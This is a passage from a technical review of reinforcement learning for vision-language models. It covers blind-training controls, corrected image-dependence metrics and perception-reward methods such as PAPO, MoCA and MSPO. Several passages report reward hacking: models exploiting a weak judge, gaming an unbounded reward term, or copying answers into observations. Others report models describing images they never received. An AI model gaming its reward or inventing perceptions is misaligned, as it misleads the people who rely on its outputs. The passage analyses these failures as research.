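Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the image by replacing the image while the model answers. To test whether the model learned from the images during training, they use a control called blind training. They run the same reinforcement learning on the same questions with every image missing or blank, then test the model with real images. On ordinary geometry and physics problems, blind training produces a large part of the gain from training with images. Ye and colleagues also designed tasks that a model can rarely solve without the image. On these tasks, blind training produces almost no gain, while training with images makes the model much better at finding things in a picture.

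### Training on gray canvases

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,288 problems from Geometry3K. They kept the vision encoder and projector frozen and rewarded only correct answers. The training runs differed in what accompanied each question: the real diagram, a written caption of it, no image, or a uniform gray canvas. The same 3-billion-parameter model had written the captions without seeing the questions. The researchers trained three models of each kind and tested them on 601 other problems, with and without the diagrams. The first row gives the starting model's accuracy, and the others give the change in percentage points:

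| Trained with | Tested with the diagram | Tested with a gray canvas | Tested with no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Real diagrams | +23.8 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Captions | +17.1 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| No images | +13.7 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Gray canvases | +12.5 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

Training on gray canvases produced 52% of the gain from training on real diagrams. At 7 billion parameters, the share was 78% (95% confidence interval 64% to 92%), but that figure comes from only one run on gray canvases and one on real diagrams.

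The gains from blind training almost disappear when the test has no diagrams either. The triangle problem shows how training without images can produce gains that depend on having images at test. After reading the 6 and the 10 from the diagram, a model still has to choose the Pythagorean theorem, subtract the squares, and finish the calculation. It can practise these steps on problems without diagrams. Suppose it reads the numbers correctly 60% of the time and then solves 30% of those problems, for an overall accuracy of 18%. If blind training raises the share it solves from 30% to 50%, overall accuracy rises to 30%, even though the model reads diagrams no better than before. If the test leaves out the diagram, the model has no numbers to calculate with, so its better algebra can't help.

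Part of the gain comes from giving answers in a form the checker can read, which the starting model failed to do on 104 of the 601 problems. On the other 497, training with gray canvases still produced 51% of the gain from training with real diagrams.

### Why questions that need an image can teach without it

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, found the same effect in physics and mathematics, using black images. They trained only on questions that GPT-5-mini had judged to need the image. For the test, they wrote each physics problem in several versions, from one entirely in text to one entirely in an image. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

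| Version | Before training | Trained with images | Trained blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in text | 9.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| All in an image | 6.4% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

The accuracy gap between the text and image versions widened from 3.5 percentage points to 7.5 after normal training and 7.9 after blind training. Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that neither kind of training fixed the model's trouble with images. But a gap in percentage points tends to widen when all scores rise. Accuracy on the image version was 65% of that on the text version before training, 59% after normal training and 62% after blind training, so having to read the problem from an image remained about as large an obstacle as before. On two other physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, training with images clearly did better than blind training for this model.

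A question that can't be answered without its image can still be useful for training as part of a large set of similar questions. The wording, the answer options and the typical size of an answer all give clues, and the model practises general problem solving whenever a guess earns a reward. When Xiang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the training text, training without images still raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MathVerse by about 27 points at its best checkpoint. When they deleted all of the text, the gain fell to nearly zero. The answer options were one important source of clues in mathematics, but no single part of the text explained the effect in physics.

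Both groups trained only Qwen models, some of which also improve at mathematics when rewarded at random. In other model families, training without the image could produce a smaller share of the gain.

### How much of a test score needs the image

Researchers can also leave training alone and remove the image only for the test. The simplest measure is the share of its accuracy that a model keeps, but this gives credit for guessing. If a model scores 50% with the image and 25% without it on questions with four options, it keeps half of its accuracy by doing no better than chance. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy c expected from guessing:

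corrected share = (accuracy without the image − c) / (accuracy with the image − c)

On MathVista's multiple-choice questions, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% with the image and 51.2% without it, and guessing would give 33.2%. The corrected share is (51.2 − 33.2) / (72.5 − 33.2) ≈ 46%. For free-form answers, c is zero. The correction changes how some multiple-choice benchmarks compare:

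| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Guessing | Share kept | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 85% | 66% |
| MMMU | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 82% | 62% |
| MathVista | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 71% | 46% |
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 83% | 27% |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 47% | −3% |

BLINK, a set of perception tasks, is similar to MathVerse before the correction but very different after it. MMStar, whose designers removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, depends almost entirely on the image. MathVista and MathVerse, on which most studies of RLVR with images report their gains, are much weaker tests of perception.

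Larger models also score well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on six benchmarks without telling them that the images were missing. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, and often described images they had never received. These percentages are not corrected for guessing. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without. It therefore kept 63% of its accuracy, or about 45% if the 25% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores.

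Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. But the rule also removes questions that a model answers correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently among four options would eliminate 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% of the questions, even if the text contained no clues. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) similarly counts a question as answerable without its image if any of five models gets it right, and 46% of questions met this criterion. It also reports a more informative figure, the gain in accuracy from having the image, which ranged from 1 to 77 points depending on the subject area.

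The clearest case of a model learning to answer image questions without images comes from Asadi and colleagues, who fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, the model beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### The blind tests in *Thinking with Deltas*

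Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, report the most extreme results for models trained with RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with real images, on the questions collected for VL-Rethinker, and removed the images only at test. These are averages over six benchmarks of visual mathematics and science:

| Test input | Trained with GRPO | Trained with DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 62.0% | 55.8% |
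| Black or white image | 59.8% | 55.4% |
| No image | 58.3% | 56.3% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the models had become "blind reasoners" that exploit patterns in the text. If so, a model could do nearly everything these benchmarks measure without looking at the images.

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. On Geometry3K, the GRPO model scored 40.2% with the diagrams and 37.8% with blank images. The 7-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained on real diagrams fell from 48.3% to 12.5% in the same comparison. The two models were trained on different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Gao and colleagues also report that masking parts of the diagrams cut the untrained model's score on Geometry3K from 33.8% to 8.0%.

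One of their examples, a question about a bar chart of sales in two stores, is especially hard to explain. Without the chart, the model gives six sales figures for three of the items, and they match the ones it reads when it has the chart. It could not have worked these out from the question. It may have memorized the test, or it may have received the image after all. Gemini 3 Pro, which shortened the examples for publication, may also have introduced the figures.

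### One question, two images

To measure perception more directly, Ye and colleagues made pairs of images that share a question but have different answers. In one pair, each image shows eight labelled points on a coordinate plane, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In the first image, that point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second, K8 has moved to (6, −1) and everything else is the same, so the answer is 6.

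A model that ignores the image and always picks its most likely answer gives the same answer for both images in a pair. If it answers −1, it gets the first image right and the second wrong. Across many such pairs, it could get half of the individual answers right, but it would score exactly zero if credit required getting both answers in a pair right.

The triangle problem could have such a pair too, with the 10 next to AB in one diagram and next to BC in the other.

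Ye and colleagues ask about the same scene in three ways:

- **Marked point:** the question names K8, and an arrow in the image marks it. The model only has to read a value.
- **Named point:** the question names K8, and the model has to find it.
- **Discovery:** the question describes the target only as the lowest point, so the model has to work out which point that is, find it, and read its coordinate.

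The 3-billion-parameter models trained on Geometry3K were tested on 300 pairs of plots with marked points and 600 with named points. Training with real diagrams raised accuracy on marked points by 14.3 percentage points, and training with gray canvases raised it by 13.8. On named points, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points with real diagrams and fell by 2.8 with gray canvases. So ordinary training, even without images, made the models better at giving a value once they knew where to look, but it hardly helped them find the right place. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on named points, by 3.5 percentage points with real diagrams, but its change of 1.2 with gray canvases could be chance.

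### Loss of grounding in long runs

Ye and colleagues also trained the smaller model for 400 steps, with real diagrams throughout, in two separate runs. Grounding here means accuracy on the 600 pairs with named points:

| Steps | Geometry3K, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Grounding, run 1 | Grounding, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
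| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

After 400 steps, the model was far better at geometry problems than at the start and worse at finding a named point. Its point-finding score fell by 7.0 points from step 100 onward in one run and by 5.2 in the other, and both drops are statistically significant. The benchmark scores at steps 100 and 400 are close, so they give little sign of this decline. In the first run, 137 of the 601 benchmark answers switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of three correct answers. Stopping at step 200 would have given the best benchmark score in both runs and kept nearly all of the model's ability to find named points.

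The experiment does not identify the cause, because unlike the 100-step runs, these runs also trained the vision encoder, used a larger set of problems and rewarded the answer's format. Damage to the encoder may be the cause, but the language model can also lose grounding when the encoder is frozen. The three models trained on gray canvases had frozen encoders, and each lost 45 to 51 pairs that the starting model had solved and gained about half as many. They mostly lost the same pairs, and gave the same wrong answer in 39 of the 40 cases that all three got wrong. The most common mistake was to answer 1 when the coordinate was −1. Models trained on real diagrams often made the same errors, so the training images cannot be the source.

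### Training on tasks that require looking

Ye and colleagues argue that RLVR can improve perception only if the correct answer depends on the image and the model succeeds some of the time. They built a training set from two versions each of 720 scenes containing 8 or 12 points. For each image, the model has to give a coordinate in response to one prompt, as in the K8 example, and identify the point that fits a description in response to another, for a total of 2,880 prompts. In a third of the scenes, the target moves between versions. In another third, a different point becomes the target, and in the rest, the change is irrelevant and the answer stays the same.

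Before training, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the image and 16 without it. Without the image, the 7-billion-parameter model got 133 of 46,080 answers right, or 0.3%. For 93% of the prompts, it did better with the image and was right in some attempts but not all.

Training used standard GRPO, which scored each response separately for its answer and its format, with no bonus for solving both images of a pair or for describing an image accurately. The encoder and projector stayed frozen, so a given image produced the same visual tokens before and after training.

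The main test used new scenes with 20 points, more than any scene in training. Questions about marked and named points were also absent from the training set. These scores count single answers, not pairs:

| 7-billion-parameter model | Discovery | Named point | Marked point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.5% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| Gray canvases, 30 steps | 38.5% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Real images, 30 steps | 74.0% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
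| Real images, 100 steps | 87.5% | 95.0% | 89.0% |

The trained model's discovery accuracy fell to zero when gray canvases replaced the test images. In the 30-step comparison, repeated with four random seeds, real images beat gray ones by 34 to 38 points. There is no blind run of 100 steps, so only the first 30 steps have a matching control.

Because the encoder did not change, the improvement must come from the language model making better use of visual tokens that already contained the coordinates. An ordinary reward for the answer was enough to produce this improvement. The model also got better at working out which point a question meant. Before training, it could not identify the target in 35 of the 200 discovery questions. Within 30 steps, the number of those 35 it answered correctly rose from 5 to 22.

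Models can learn discovery without being trained on it. Ye and colleagues trained three models on two separate tasks, finding named points and naming the point that fits a description. These models scored 70 to 72% on discovery, compared with 73 to 76% for models trained on it directly, so they had largely learned to combine the two skills.

The reward is a poor guide to when to stop such training. The reward exceeded 97% of its maximum by step 13, shortly after the model had seen every prompt once, but discovery on separate scenes with 12 and 20 points kept improving until step 75.

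### When a caption gives the answer away

The design of these tasks nearly guarantees that blind training will fail. A model that sees only gray canvases almost never answers correctly, so it gets almost no reward for correctness to learn from. In a more revealing control, Ye and colleagues kept the images and added captions that a larger model had written without seeing the questions. For scenes with 8 and 12 points, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model could answer 58% and 45% of discovery questions from such captions alone.

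Models trained with captions earned as much reward by the end of training as those trained without them, and answered 97 to 99% of the training questions correctly after 30 steps. But when they were tested on images alone, their discovery accuracy had risen by only 12.0 points on average, compared with 32.3 for models trained on images alone. Even when they were given captions during testing, their accuracy was at most 65.5%.

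Training with the same images and reward therefore taught much less about looking when the text offered an easier way to answer. Captions also made the questions easier from the start, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference, because a group of responses that are all correct provides no learning signal.

This fits the results on Geometry3K, where a model can earn rewards by improving its algebra or by learning what answers to expect. It also suggests that adding image questions to the training data may do little to improve perception if the model can answer many of them from the wording alone.

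### Mixing in ordinary questions

Training only on coordinate plots damages other abilities. Ye and colleagues therefore mixed the new prompts with ordinary ones from the VL-Rethinker collection and trained the larger model on each mixture for 30 steps, with the same total number of prompts. Discovery here is again for scenes with 20 points, but from a separate set:

| Share of constructed prompts | Discovery | New VL-Rethinker questions | MathVista | BLINK |
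|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| None | 46.0% | 54.8% | – | – |
| One third | 74.5% | 51.9% | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| Two thirds | 74.0% | 52.2% | – | – |
| All | 80.0% | 41.9% | 53.2% | 45.7% |

The one-third mixture achieved 83% of the full gain in discovery without lowering the other scores below their starting values, but it scored about three points lower than ordinary training on the VL-Rethinker questions. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

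The losses in the last row may come more from answer format than from perception. On new VL-Rethinker questions, they were concentrated in multiple choice, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. The coordinate questions have no answer options, so the model may have become less likely to choose one.

### From coordinate plots to other images

The new skill carried over to similar plots: accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8% on the 600 pairs with named points, which the researchers had made before the training set. On plots with marked points in a different style, accuracy rose by at most about five percentage points. A second constructed training set, built from three templates, made models better at reading marked values but not at finding named points. A training task therefore has to exercise the skill the model lacks, as well as require the image.

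There is little sign of a broader improvement. On BLINK, the one-third mixture scored only 1.1 points above the starting model, which could be chance. Ye and colleagues trained only two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and did not try constructed tasks based on photographs. A program can draw two plots that differ in exactly one fact, with a known answer for each. Editing a photograph that precisely is much harder, and someone would have to check that the question can't be answered without the image.

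Because the encoder was frozen, the results also apply only to details that the visual tokens already contain.

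## Rewarding accurate perception as well as correct answers

Researchers can keep ordinary geometry and chart problems but change the training signal to reward the model separately for reading the image accurately. Seven methods from 2025 and 2026 take this approach, differing mainly in how they estimate whether the model read the image correctly.

### Credit for the wrong response

Suppose a model attempts the triangle problem eight times and half of the answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so an answer-only reward produces these advantages:

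| Responses | Reading of the diagram | Answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | correct | correct | +1 |
| 1 | wrong | correct | +1 |
| 1 | correct | wrong | −1 |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | −1 |

The lucky guess, which assigns the 6 to BC, gets full credit, while the response that reads every label correctly but miscalculates is penalized. This is a credit-assignment problem because the algorithm receives a single reward at the end and has to divide it among the steps that led to the answer.

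The signal for perception is weak but not absent. The four accurate readings get an average advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, and the four misreadings get −0.5. If the advantage depended only on the reading, the averages would be +1 and −1. The signal shrinks towards zero as misreadings more often lead to correct answers and accurate readings more often lead to wrong ones.

### Checking what the response says

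In Perception-R1, Xiao and colleagues add a reward for describing the image accurately. Gemini 2.5 Pro first solved the training problems, and the researchers kept the solutions with correct answers. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then extracted the facts that each solution had taken from the diagram. For the triangle, these might be "AC = 6", "AB = 10" and "the angle at C is a right angle". During training, a language model judges whether each response reflects these facts. The reward is

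R = αf + βa + γv + p

Here f is the format reward, a is 1 for a correct answer, v is the share of the listed facts that the response reflects, and p is a penalty for repetition.

In the group of eight, suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the format is always correct, and each misreading gets one of the three facts wrong. Compared with an answer-only reward, the lucky guess's advantage drops from +1 to +0.76, and that of the accurate response with the wrong answer rises from −1 to −0.76. Their signs would change only if γ were above 3. The extra reward matters more when all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, because differences in v then provide the only learning signal.

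Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,442 Geometry3K problems. They found minor errors in the facts for 4 of 100 problems. Averaging their results over eight benchmarks separates the effects of the perception reward and the repetition penalty:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 50.6% |
| With the repetition penalty only | 51.7% |
| With the perception reward only | 51.6% |
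| With both | 53.0% |

The full method gains 2.4 points over GRPO, but the perception reward accounts for only 1.0 to 1.4 of those points. Values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalization, in which dividing by the standard deviation cancels γ if responses differ only in v.

The penalty was added because the perception reward made responses more repetitive. The reward also checks only the listed facts, so a response can mention a triangle that does not exist without lowering v. A weak judge makes the reward easier to game. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, but the trained model scored 46.1% on MathVerse, below the starting model's 47.4%.

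Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, avoid the need for a list of facts. Their method, Modality-Aware Credit Assignment (MoCA), works like this:

1. The model writes its observations and its reasoning in separately labelled blocks.
2. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, receives the question and the observations but not the image. If it reaches the correct answer, the perception reward P is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
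3. The total reward is R = O + λP, where O is the reward for the vision-language model's own answer. The advantage A is R minus the group's mean.
4. If the model's own answer is wrong, the advantage of its observation tokens changes to A + α₁|A| when P = 1, which shields them from blame, or to A − α₂|A| when P = 0, which increases the blame.

With λ, α₁ and α₂ all set to 0.5, the response that reads the triangle correctly but miscalculates gets −0.31 for its reasoning and only −0.16 for its observations. The three responses that fail at both get −0.81 and −1.22.

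The text-only model approves the false description behind the lucky guess, because it also calculates 24 from "BC = 6" and "AB = 10". It tests whether a description is sufficient to reach the answer, not whether it is true. A model could also write its answer into the observations for the solver to copy, and a penalty on observations longer than a set limit, such as 800 tokens, would not prevent this.

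Human annotators checked 979 descriptions and agreed with the solver on 86.3%. The solver was wrong on 14% of the sufficient descriptions and 13% of the insufficient ones, so it was not noticeably biased toward rejecting descriptions. Wang, Xu and colleagues call its errors conservative because it rejected 90 sufficient descriptions and accepted only 44 insufficient ones, but there were far fewer insufficient descriptions to accept. The annotators judged sufficiency from the text, so they could not detect a false description that led to the right answer.

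The training data combined science and mathematics problems, general visual questions, questions about fine visual detail, and documents. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two tests of small details in large images (V* and HRBench), one of infographics (InfoVQA) and MathVista:

| Version | V* | HRBench | InfoVQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.4% | 69.2% | 80.7% | 68.2% |
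| Reward for answers only | 79.7% | 70.1% | 82.3% | 74.4% |
| Both rewards, same advantage for all tokens | 83.1% | 72.5% | 84.3% | 74.1% |
| Full MoCA | 86.6% | 74.2% | 87.0% | 73.8% |

Without the perception reward, accuracy on V* is 6.9 points lower. About half of that difference comes from the extra reward and half from directing credit to the observation tokens. The answer reward and the new data had already added 8.3 points, so comparing MoCA with the starting model overstates its effect. On MathVista, the model trained only on answers scored slightly higher than the one trained with the perception reward.

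A model can also learn to game the reward for correct answers. When an ordinary language-model judge marked the answers and there was no perception reward, the model being trained learned to exploit the judge and scored 78.4% on V*. MoCA instead gives the judge a fixed procedure, which raised the judge's accuracy from 79.1% to 91.9% on 273 difficult comparisons of answers.

### Asking the model about the image

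A checklist tests perception outside the chain of thought. For the triangle, one question might be "What length is marked on AB?", with the answer 10. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, had GPT-4.1 write such questions for each training problem. Their method, PEARL, samples five responses to the checklist and five to the problem itself. If c is the average share of checklist questions answered correctly, training proceeds as follows:

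- If c = 0, the model skips the original problem.
- Otherwise, every advantage for the original problem is multiplied by min(c, 0.5).
- The model also trains on the checklist, with a weight of 0.1: J = J(problem) + 0.1 × J(checklist).

The multiplier cannot solve the credit problem within a group, because c is the same for every response to a problem. When c is 0.5 or higher, the lucky guess gets +0.5 and the accurate response with the wrong answer gets −0.5. The multiplier mainly reduces the weight of problems whose images the model reads very poorly.

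Training on the checklist contributes more. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method averaged 47.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.8% when the checklist weight was set to zero and 44.2% for GRPO. In a separate experiment, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on checklists for Geometry3K raised its average from 40.1% to 42.4%, compared with 43.0% for GRPO on the problems themselves. Training on simple visual questions can therefore improve mathematics scores without training on full problems.

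Adding PEARL's components one at a time shows that part of its gain has little to do with perception. The checklist raised the average from 44.2% to 45.8%. Filtering out uninformative groups and removing the drift penalty brought it to 46.7%, and the multiplier and the rule for skipping problems brought it to 47.9%. Longer checklists based on detailed image descriptions did not help, giving an average of only 45.5%.

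| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.8% | 34.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.1% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.6% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

The advantage over GRPO shrinks from 5.0 points at 3 billion parameters to 1.4 at 32 billion. Qwen3-VL-8B doesn't fit this trend, but its runs limited responses to 2,048 tokens. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is strict for a model that tends to write longer chains of thought, and it may explain why GRPO made the model worse.

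A model can also do well on a checklist without using what it sees. Because it answers the checklist separately, it can correctly assign the 10 to AB in the checklist and still assign it to BC in its solution. Some of PEARL's questions also have answers in the problem text or require a calculation. Cho and colleagues wrote stricter checklists that ask only about visible facts needed for the solution. In their own method, the stricter checklists raised average accuracy from 36.0% to 37.2%.

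That method, Module-Specific Policy Optimization (MSPO), uses the checklist to train only the vision encoder:

1. The model answers every checklist question 12 times. Its first answers to all the questions form one trial, its second answers form another, and so on.
2. A trial gets a sign P of +1 if more than 70% of its answers are correct, and −1 otherwise.
3. A short checklist is weak evidence, so MSPO estimates the probability p* that the model's true accuracy is above 70%. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates on the observed answers. The trial's reward is S = P × |2p* − 1|.
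4. MSPO turns these rewards into advantages by comparing the trials, as GRPO does with responses. It then sets any advantage whose sign disagrees with P to zero.
5. It multiplies the result by 0.9 × √(u(1 − u)), where u is the share of correct answers to the original problem.

With three questions, a perfect trial gives p* = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76 and a reward of +0.52. Two correct answers give a reward of −0.30, and none gives −0.98. The encoder learns only from this reward, while the projector and the language model still learn from the final answer.

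But much of perception takes place in the language model, where a lucky guess still gets +1 and a response that reads the image accurately but gives the wrong answer still gets −1. The last step also keeps the encoder from learning when the model never solves a problem because it always misreads the diagram. In that case u is 0, even if the checklist reveals the misreading.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with different signals for the encoder and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

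| Signal that updates the encoder | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer (GRPO) | 35.2% |
| None (encoder frozen) | 35.9% |
| Final answer and checklist | 36.1% |
| Checklist only (MSPO) | 37.2% |

Freezing the encoder alone provides a third of MSPO's gain over GRPO, which suggests that the answer reward was a poor training signal for the encoder. When both signals updated the whole model, the average fell to 34.0%. PEARL also trains the whole model on both signals and gains from it, so this result may depend on training details, including how much weight the checklist gets.

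MSPO's gain also depends on its settings. Cho and colleagues varied the 70% threshold and the 0.9 multiplier in 35 combinations. All of them beat GRPO, but they averaged 36.2%, only 0.3 points above the run with a frozen encoder. The researchers chose their settings using separate validation problems, and those settings also had the highest benchmark average.

### Comparing predictions with a damaged image

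Annotations and checklists take work to prepare. Wang, Guo and colleagues avoid both with Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), which rewards the model for depending on the image. It hides a large share of the image patches at random, often 60%, and compares the model's predictions for the same response with the full and the masked image. PAPO adds three terms to GRPO's objective:

J = J(GRPO) + γK − η₁H − η₂H(masked)

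K = r − ln r − 1

For each token, r is its probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one. H and H(masked) are the entropies of the model's predictions with the full and masked images, respectively. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

Suppose the model has written "AB =" and gives "10" a probability of 0.8 with the full diagram and 0.2 with the masked one. Then r = 4 and K ≈ 1.61. For a word like "therefore", which has about the same probability in both cases, K is close to zero. Maximizing K makes the model's statements depend more on the image, but it does not make them correct, because a false "BC = 10" can depend on the image just as much. Only the answer reward favors the accurate reading.

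Wang, Guo and colleagues trained several models on the VL-Rethinker collection and averaged nine test scores:

| Model | GRPO | PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.8% | 49.3% |

At 7 billion parameters, the score on one counting test rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, which accounts for 1.8 points of the 2.9-point average gain. The other eight scores rose by an average of 1.3 points. The paper's headline improvement of up to 17.5% is a relative gain over DAPO, whose 7-billion-parameter run collapsed during training. In a manual check of errors, PAPO made 30.5% fewer perception errors than GRPO.

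The model can game K because it has no upper limit. If the masked probability of "10" fell from 0.2 to 0.002, r would rise to 400 and K to about 393, with no improvement in how the model reads the full diagram. With γ = 0.02 and no entropy terms, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed and filled its reasoning with unrelated words. Its predictions became more spread out for both versions of the image, which suggested using entropy to stop the collapse. The researchers tried four remedies:

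| Addition to PAPO at 7 billion parameters | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger drift penalty | 60.4% |
| Entropy term for the full image | 61.1% |
| Entropy term for the masked image | delayed the collapse |
| Both entropy terms | 61.7% |

The entropy terms do not always prevent collapse. At γ = 0.04, even the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed, and its average fell to 34.4%. Hiding the whole image also made collapse more likely and brought smaller gains, because the model can then raise K by reacting to the presence of an image, whatever it shows.

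Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization (VPPO) uses a similar comparison to decide which tokens to train on. It measures how much each token's prediction changes when parts of the image are blacked out. In simplified form, it replaces the advantage Aᵢ of response i with

Aᵢₜ = wᵢ × mᵢₜ × Aᵢ

The weight wᵢ reflects how much the whole response depends on the image, and mᵢₜ is 1 for the tokens that depend on it most and 0 for the rest. Cho and colleagues applied an adapted version of this dependence measure to about a million reasoning tokens and found that 3.2% of them accounted for 74.1% of the total dependence on the image.

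VPPO concentrates credit on the tokens that depend most on the image, but it doesn't check whether those tokens are correct. In the response that reads the triangle correctly and then miscalculates, those tokens are probably the labels taken from the diagram, so VPPO would penalize them and might not penalize the faulty arithmetic. In the lucky guess, it would give most of the credit to "BC = 6".

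VPPO also has a weakness if a model learns to make its predictions more sensitive to missing patches without reading the image better. Responses with a larger wᵢ still get larger updates, although a larger wᵢ does not by itself increase the reward.

*Thinking with Deltas*, by Gao, Wang and colleagues, adds a third version of the image, with noise that should leave its meaning intact. Its objective is

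J = J(GRPO) + λ₁D(masked) − λ₂D(noisy) − λ₃[H(masked) + H(noisy)]

D measures how much the predictions differ from those for the original image. The model should change its predictions when the number 10 disappears behind a mask, but not when the picture is slightly grainy. A model could satisfy the noise term by ignoring the image, which the masking term discourages, or by spreading its probability evenly over all tokens, which the entropy terms discourage.

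The researchers trained separate models on mathematics and medical images. Averaged over ten benchmarks, these are the results at 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.4% |
| GRPO with the noise term | 67.0% |
| PAPO | 67.2% |
| GRPO with the masking term | 68.1% |
| Full method | 69.7% |

Both terms help, and masking helps more. Hiding 60% of the patches worked best for mathematics and 20% for medical images, where small details can change the diagnosis.

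The comparison with PAPO is less independent than it seems. Gao, Wang and colleagues state that they reproduced all the baselines in the same environment. But at 3 billion parameters, their six mathematics scores for GRPO and their six for PAPO all match those in PAPO's paper to within a tenth of a point. New training runs would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the scores were probably copied. Their blind tests also contain results that are hard to explain, which is another reason to treat their gains cautiously.

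### The same methods on the same problems

Cho and colleagues retrained several methods on Geometry3K from the same starting models. They left out PEARL and MoCA because no training code was available. The first two columns of results give average accuracy on their seven benchmarks. The last two give each method's gain over GRPO at 7 billion parameters, in percentage points, in these runs and in the method's own paper:

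| Method | 3B | 7B | Gain here | Gain in its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.61% | 40.93% | – | – |
| GRPO | 35.20% | 41.98% | – | – |
| PAPO | 35.50% | 41.06% | −0.9 | +2.9 |
| Perception-R1 | 34.77% | 41.27% | −0.7 | +2.4 |
| VPPO | 35.38% | 42.01% | 0.0 | – |
| MSPO | 37.21% | 44.03% | +2.1 | +2.1 |

The benchmarks differ between papers, so the last two columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, the gains from PAPO and Perception-R1 disappear at 7 billion parameters. GRPO, PAPO, Perception-R1 and VPPO differ by at most about a point, which is too little to rank them without repeated training runs. MSPO's lead is larger and appears at both sizes.

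But the comparison comes from MSPO's developers, who tuned their own method extensively and ran the others with the same general settings. Training lasted only 16 steps on a small set of geometry problems. It also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The PAPO paper reports that its advantage over GRPO starts to appear at around 25 steps, so these runs may have been too short to show it. Perception-R1 trained on only the 1,442 problems with annotations, while the other baselines trained on all 2,101.

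MSPO had another advantage over GRPO because it trained only on groups with both correct and wrong answers. In the GRPO run, 846 of 2,048 groups were all correct or all wrong, so the model learned nothing from them. This can't explain the whole difference, since DAPO also discards such groups and scored almost the same as GRPO at both sizes.

The PEARL paper provides another comparison, which is more favorable to PAPO. For models trained on the VL-Rethinker collection, PAPO beats GRPO by 1.2 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.5 at 7 billion. Combined with DAPO, it gains 2.5 points at the smaller size but loses about half a point at the larger one. PAPO therefore seems to help in some settings, but by less than its own paper reports.

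Average benchmark accuracy is also a poor measure of perception itself, so Cho and colleagues tested perception separately. They gave the 3-billion-parameter models 943 simple checklist questions about labels and markings in new geometry problems and sampled 12 answers to each. Both models had been through training designed to improve perception, but MSPO answered only 62.6% correctly and PAPO 61.1%. The scores were close even though only MSPO had trained on questions of this kind.

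## Training perception directly and letting the model look again

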